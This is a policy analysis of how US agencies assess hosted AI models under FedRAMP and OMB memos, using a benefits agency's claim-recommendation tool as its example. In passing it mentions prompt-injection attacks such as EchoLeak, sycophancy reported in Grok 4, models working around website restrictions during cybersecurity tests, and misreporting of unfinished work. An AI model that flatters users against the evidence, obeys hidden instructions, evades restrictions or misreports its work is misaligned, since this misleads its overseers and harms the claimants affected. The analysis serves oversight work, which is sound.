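| Subject | What the agency can take from FedRAMP | What it must establish itself |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Evidence on the provider's encryption, access controls, logging and staff | An ATO covering its own application, accounts and databases |
| Performance before launch | Nothing on the accuracy of recommendations | Tests that reflect expected real-world results |
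| Effects on claimants | Security evidence relevant to privacy | An impact assessment, an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk |
| Performance after launch | Notices of significant changes and reports of security incidents | Continued testing and periodic human review |
| Caseworkers | Nothing, since the training controls cover the provider's staff | Training on this tool and how to interpret its output |
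| Human control | Access limits within the provider's service | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Wrong decisions | Nothing | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Nothing | A way for caseworkers and the public to comment, where appropriate |

The agency can't inspect the weights of most hosted models, but it must still test them. It can send prompts to the service and examine the replies, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. If it runs its own evaluation, the memo on buying requires it to choose the data. The data should closely resemble real cases, and the vendor shouldn't be able to see them. A vendor that had seen the test claims could tune its model to them and raise its score without improving the model's performance on other claims.

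Some of the agency's old decisions were wrong, so instead of using them as the standard for checking the model, it could have two experienced adjudicators decide 400 recent claims without seeing the model's recommendations. If the model disagrees with them on 12, its error rate in the sample is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 1.7% and 5.2%. If the agency handles 50,000 similar claims a year, it should expect between about 860 and 2,600 wrong recommendations a year.

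Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often caseworkers get claims wrong on their own, so the agency should have them decide the same 400 claims without the model. The impact assessment must in any case compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process.

The average could also hide a higher error rate for one group. If 40 of the 400 claims were in Spanish and they included four of the 12 errors, their error rate would be 10%, with a likely range of 4% to 23%. The agency would need to test many more Spanish claims to tell a moderate problem from a severe one.

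The agency should also test the caseworkers and the model together, for example by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a trial and counting how many the caseworkers correct. If they approve nearly all of them, human review provides little protection against the model's errors.

An independent reviewer then has to examine the impact assessment. The reviewer works for the agency but must not have been involved in developing the tool, and sends any comments to the official who accepts the risk. A FedRAMP assessor comes from outside the agency, and the provider pays for the assessment. Either may have a reason to be lenient, because the agency reviewer's boss may want the project to go ahead and the assessor may want the provider's business next year.

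#### When the provider changes the model

The assessment must include a plan for reassessing the tool after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. FedRAMP's similar term, "significant change", is about security. Adding a newer model can therefore count as an adaptive change under FedRAMP's rules, which allow notice up to 10 business days afterward, and still require the agency to repeat its accuracy tests before relying on the tool again.

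The agency can deal with the timing in its contract. The purchasing memo encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells them to consider requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features. FedRAMP's draft rules would restrict extra security requirements, but they shouldn't prevent an agency from setting a maximum error rate for recommendations. A limit on how often the model may follow hidden instructions would be easier to dispute, because it is partly a security requirement.

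#### Pilots and waivers

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices for high-impact AI, and must safely stop using any AI that doesn't comply. Agencies can avoid this requirement in two ways.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. OMB sets no numerical threshold for "limited". The benefits agency could run one office's claims through the model for three months before completing an impact assessment, and claimants in that trial might lose benefits.

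The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, to the extent the law allows. An agency that wants to avoid the practices would find it easier to argue that its tool isn't high-impact than to go through this process.

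### What vendors must provide

Under the memo on buying, a contract must let the agency regularly evaluate performance and risk, and the vendor must give the agency the access and time to do so. The contract must also permanently bar the vendor from using the agency's nonpublic inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This ban protects the psychiatric evaluations better than the advance notice that FedRAMP requires.

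The memo exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, from these terms. A caseworker who uses the Gemini features in a word processor may therefore be using AI that the agency bought without them. The exemption probably doesn't apply if the agency bought the software mainly for its AI.

M-26-04 is broader because it applies to any language model an agency buys and directs agencies to request information about models built into other software. It requires models to be truthful when users seek facts, to acknowledge uncertainty, and not to manipulate answers in favor of ideological dogmas. These requirements address the chatbot's answers much more directly than anything in FedRAMP's control list. The "sycophantic" behavior that GSA reportedly found in Grok 4 could well violate them, since a model that agrees with a caseworker against the medical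 evidence isn't being truthful.

The evidence that agencies must request is modest, however. It consists of four items:

- The acceptable use policy
- A model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- Guides or tutorials for users
- A way to report outputs that violate the principles

A developer usually has all of these already. OMB also lets agencies decide whether to request the results of bias evaluations, benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, details of red-teaming, and any filters or instructions that a provider has added to another company's model. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticizes the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable" until they exercise an option to extend them.

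Information about a hosted model can also be harder to get. If the benefits agency buys Claude through Amazon, its contract is with Amazon, but Anthropic has most of the information about how the model was made. OMB acknowledges that what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. An agency that wants more than the published system card may have to ask both companies.

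The memo gives agencies some leverage by directing them to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But unless OMB extends it, the memo expires on December 11, 2027, 12 days before the FedRAMP statute is due to lapse.

### How agencies are applying the rules

The memo on use requires most agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and to disclose waivers and any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Outsiders can use these records to find out whether an agency has classified a benefits tool as high-impact. But each agency writes its own inventory, so an entry reporting that testing took place doesn't establish that the testing was adequate.

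Some of the clearest evidence of how officials interpret "principal basis" comes from guidance by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's conclusion that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category. Yet hiring and pre-employment screening are both on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes.

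OPM's reading is defensible if a person evaluates each applicant and the AI only helps. But almost any tool can be described as support. The benefits agency could describe its model's recommendations that way too, conclude that they aren't a principal basis for denying claims, and skip the required tests without a waiver. Whether the agency was right would depend on how often caseworkers overrule the model, which the tests would have measured.

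The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors can have trouble following the growing body of AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules. It was especially hard to tell at what stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments belonged. The timing matters because an agency that tests a model only after signing a contract has lost much of its power to demand changes.

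The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gives its contracting officers specific instructions for carrying out M-26-04. It is dated May 8, about eight weeks after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies, though the department may have met the deadline in some other way. GSA went further by testing whole families of models, but it runs a platform for the rest of the government and has a safety team to do this work, while a small benefits agency might have one data scientist.

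### FedRAMP's brief interest in model quality

FedRAMP once planned to ask providers how good their models were, but only to decide which applications to review first. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the program to give priority to generative AI. FedRAMP responded in January 2024 with a draft prioritization framework, which covered chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators. Up to three services of each kind would move to near the front of the review queue.

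To qualify for faster review, a provider would choose at least one benchmark, report its model's score and explain why the benchmark was relevant. FedRAMP planned to set each threshold at the top quarter of the benchmark's public leaderboard. It stressed that this measured eligibility and was "not a quality assessment".

The plan had serious flaws even for that limited purpose. A provider could choose whichever benchmark its model did best on. A place in the top quarter shows only that a model beat most of its competitors, which might all be bad at reading disability claims. One of the seven benchmarks that FedRAMP listed for chat interfaces was HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short computer programs, but the draft described it as a test of scientific reasoning and question answering. Somebody may have corrected this before the final version, but the error suggests that a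 security program had limited experience choosing tests of models.

The June 2024 version replaced the benchmark scores with model cards. A model card may include scores, but the developer writes it and decides which ones to report, so FedRAMP no longer set its own threshold. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) set out how the program would measure demand instead. A provider received one point for each current agency customer, half a point for each certified cloud service that used its product, and a quarter point for each potential customer. To qualify, it needed three points and at least one current customer. If too many services qualified, those with the most demand would go first.

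FedRAMP withdrew the framework in January 2025, after President Trump rescinded Biden's order. It began prioritizing AI services again that August, but asked for no information about the quality of a model's answers (FedRAMP, 2025).

| Version | Evidence about the model | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 draft | A benchmark score compared with a threshold | Type of service and demand |
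| June 2024 | A model card | Type of service and demand |
| August 2025 | None | Business features, data separation, demand, a place in GSA's catalog, readiness for a 20x assessment within two months |

The business features in the 2025 criteria include single sign-on and role-based access. For data separation, a provider must guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission. A service can show demand through interest from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

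These are sensible ways to decide which chatbot to review first, since there is little point in rushing a product that no agency wants. But neither priority status nor the certificate that follows it shows that a chatbot is accurate. Five agencies can want a chatbot that gets appeal deadlines wrong, particularly if none of them has tested it yet.

### The case for keeping FedRAMP to security

FedRAMP has consistently left agencies to assess functionality, and with good reason. One certificate serves hundreds of agencies, but whether a model is good enough depends on the job. A 3% error rate might be fine for sorting mail and unacceptable for denying disability claims, so no single score in an authorization package could establish that a model is suitable for both.

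Including an accuracy score in a FedRAMP package could do harm. These packages exist so that agencies can presume they are adequate and reuse them. This works well for encryption, because a server that encrypts one agency's files correctly will usually do so for the next agency. It works badly for accuracy, which can vary from task to task. A busy official who saw a good score on legal questions might skip testing the model on disability claims.

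FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees, and providers now change models more often than the program could review them. It took more than four years to authorize GCC High, and it did so without getting a full account of the system's encryption.

The main objection to leaving all assessment of model behavior to agencies is that it brings back the duplication FedRAMP was meant to end. Some facts about a model are much the same for every customer, such as how often it follows hidden instructions in a standard set of documents. Currently, 50 agencies could each pay to measure this, or each assume that another agency had done so. Large agencies will manage the testing, but small ones probably won't do much of it.

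### The case for adding AI requirements

Peraton Labs and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies have both argued that current security methods fall short for AI systems. Their arguments are about security practice in general, but applied to FedRAMP, they would support requiring every provider to test the models it hosts for prompt injection.

EchoLeak is a good argument for having FedRAMP assess model behavior, because the model's behavior created a risk of the kind of confidentiality breach that FedRAMP already exists to prevent. An assessor who tests the access controls but ignores the model misses part of the route an attacker would take. FedRAMP is also well placed to require this testing, because providers need its certificate to keep their federal customers. NIST's overlays, once finished, could supply the wording for the requirement.

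However, providers can tailor their systems to any standard test. FedRAMP has already found that providers aimed for its minimums and did no more. A provider could train a filter to recognize the 500 hidden instructions in an official test set and remain vulnerable to new ones that attackers write. If each new model also had to pass before agencies could use it, FedRAMP would restore much of the delay it removed when it ended prior approval of changes.

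A disclosure requirement would avoid part of this problem. The provider would run the tests, put the method and failure rate for each model in its package, and update them when it added a model. It wouldn't have to wait for approval, because there would be no pass mark. But disclosure helps only agencies that read the package, and FedRAMP has found that some officials don't.

This case applies only to failures that affect security. It gives FedRAMP no particular reason to measure whether the chatbot recommends the right decision on a disability claim, and FedRAMP's assessors would need very different skills to do so.

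### The case for a separate assessment

GSA and CAISI are already working on model tests separate from FedRAMP. A specialist team can test a model once and share the results with agencies on any cloud, whereas FedRAMP would have to examine the same version of Claude in Amazon's package and again in Google's. The team can also choose testers who understand language models. When the developer releases a new version, the team can repeat its tests without reopening the security assessment.

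The separation would also make the labels easier to understand. If a service had good encryption but a poor record on hidden instructions, an official would see both, whereas a single certificate might hide the poor record.

But a general test of a model leaves out the agency's instructions, filters and data, which can matter more than the choice of model. A separate result may also have no consequences. GSA, for example, kept Grok off its own platform but left it in the catalog from which other agencies buy. And a second government label could cause the same confusion as the first if officials treat "tested by GSA" as proof that a model can be trusted with claims.

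A separate assessment would therefore work best as a supplement to the agency's own tests. It could cover behavior that matters to nearly everyone, such as obeying hidden instructions or misreporting unfinished work, and leave the agency to test how well the model handles disability claims. This would take more money than CAISI's $10 million a year, and the government would have to let agencies see the results.

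### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to have outsiders monitor their models, under a White House accord they signed on September 29, 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials again on December 3 and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

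| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

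The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also have little to audit against at first, since the companies must hire them a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due.

It isn't clear what the auditors will examine beyond "model safety". The best clue is the White House's description of the internal controls, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report. The controls are to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This sounds like a response to the summer's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. If the auditors focus on this too, they might examine whether Claude works around restrictions on websites, but probably not whether it misreads medical evidence.

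The commitments also cover developers better than providers. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, so an auditor at OpenAI could examine the model that the benefits agency uses on Azure without looking at Microsoft's filters or abuse monitoring. The White House wording quoted by Reuters includes no audit standard, and an auditor hired by the developer has the same conflict of interest as a FedRAMP assessor paid by the provider. FedRAMP assessors at least have a common list of controls to test, and agencies can read their findings in the package. The benefits agency could ask for the auditor's report when it negotiates its next contract, but it would probably have to ask the developer as well as the provider.
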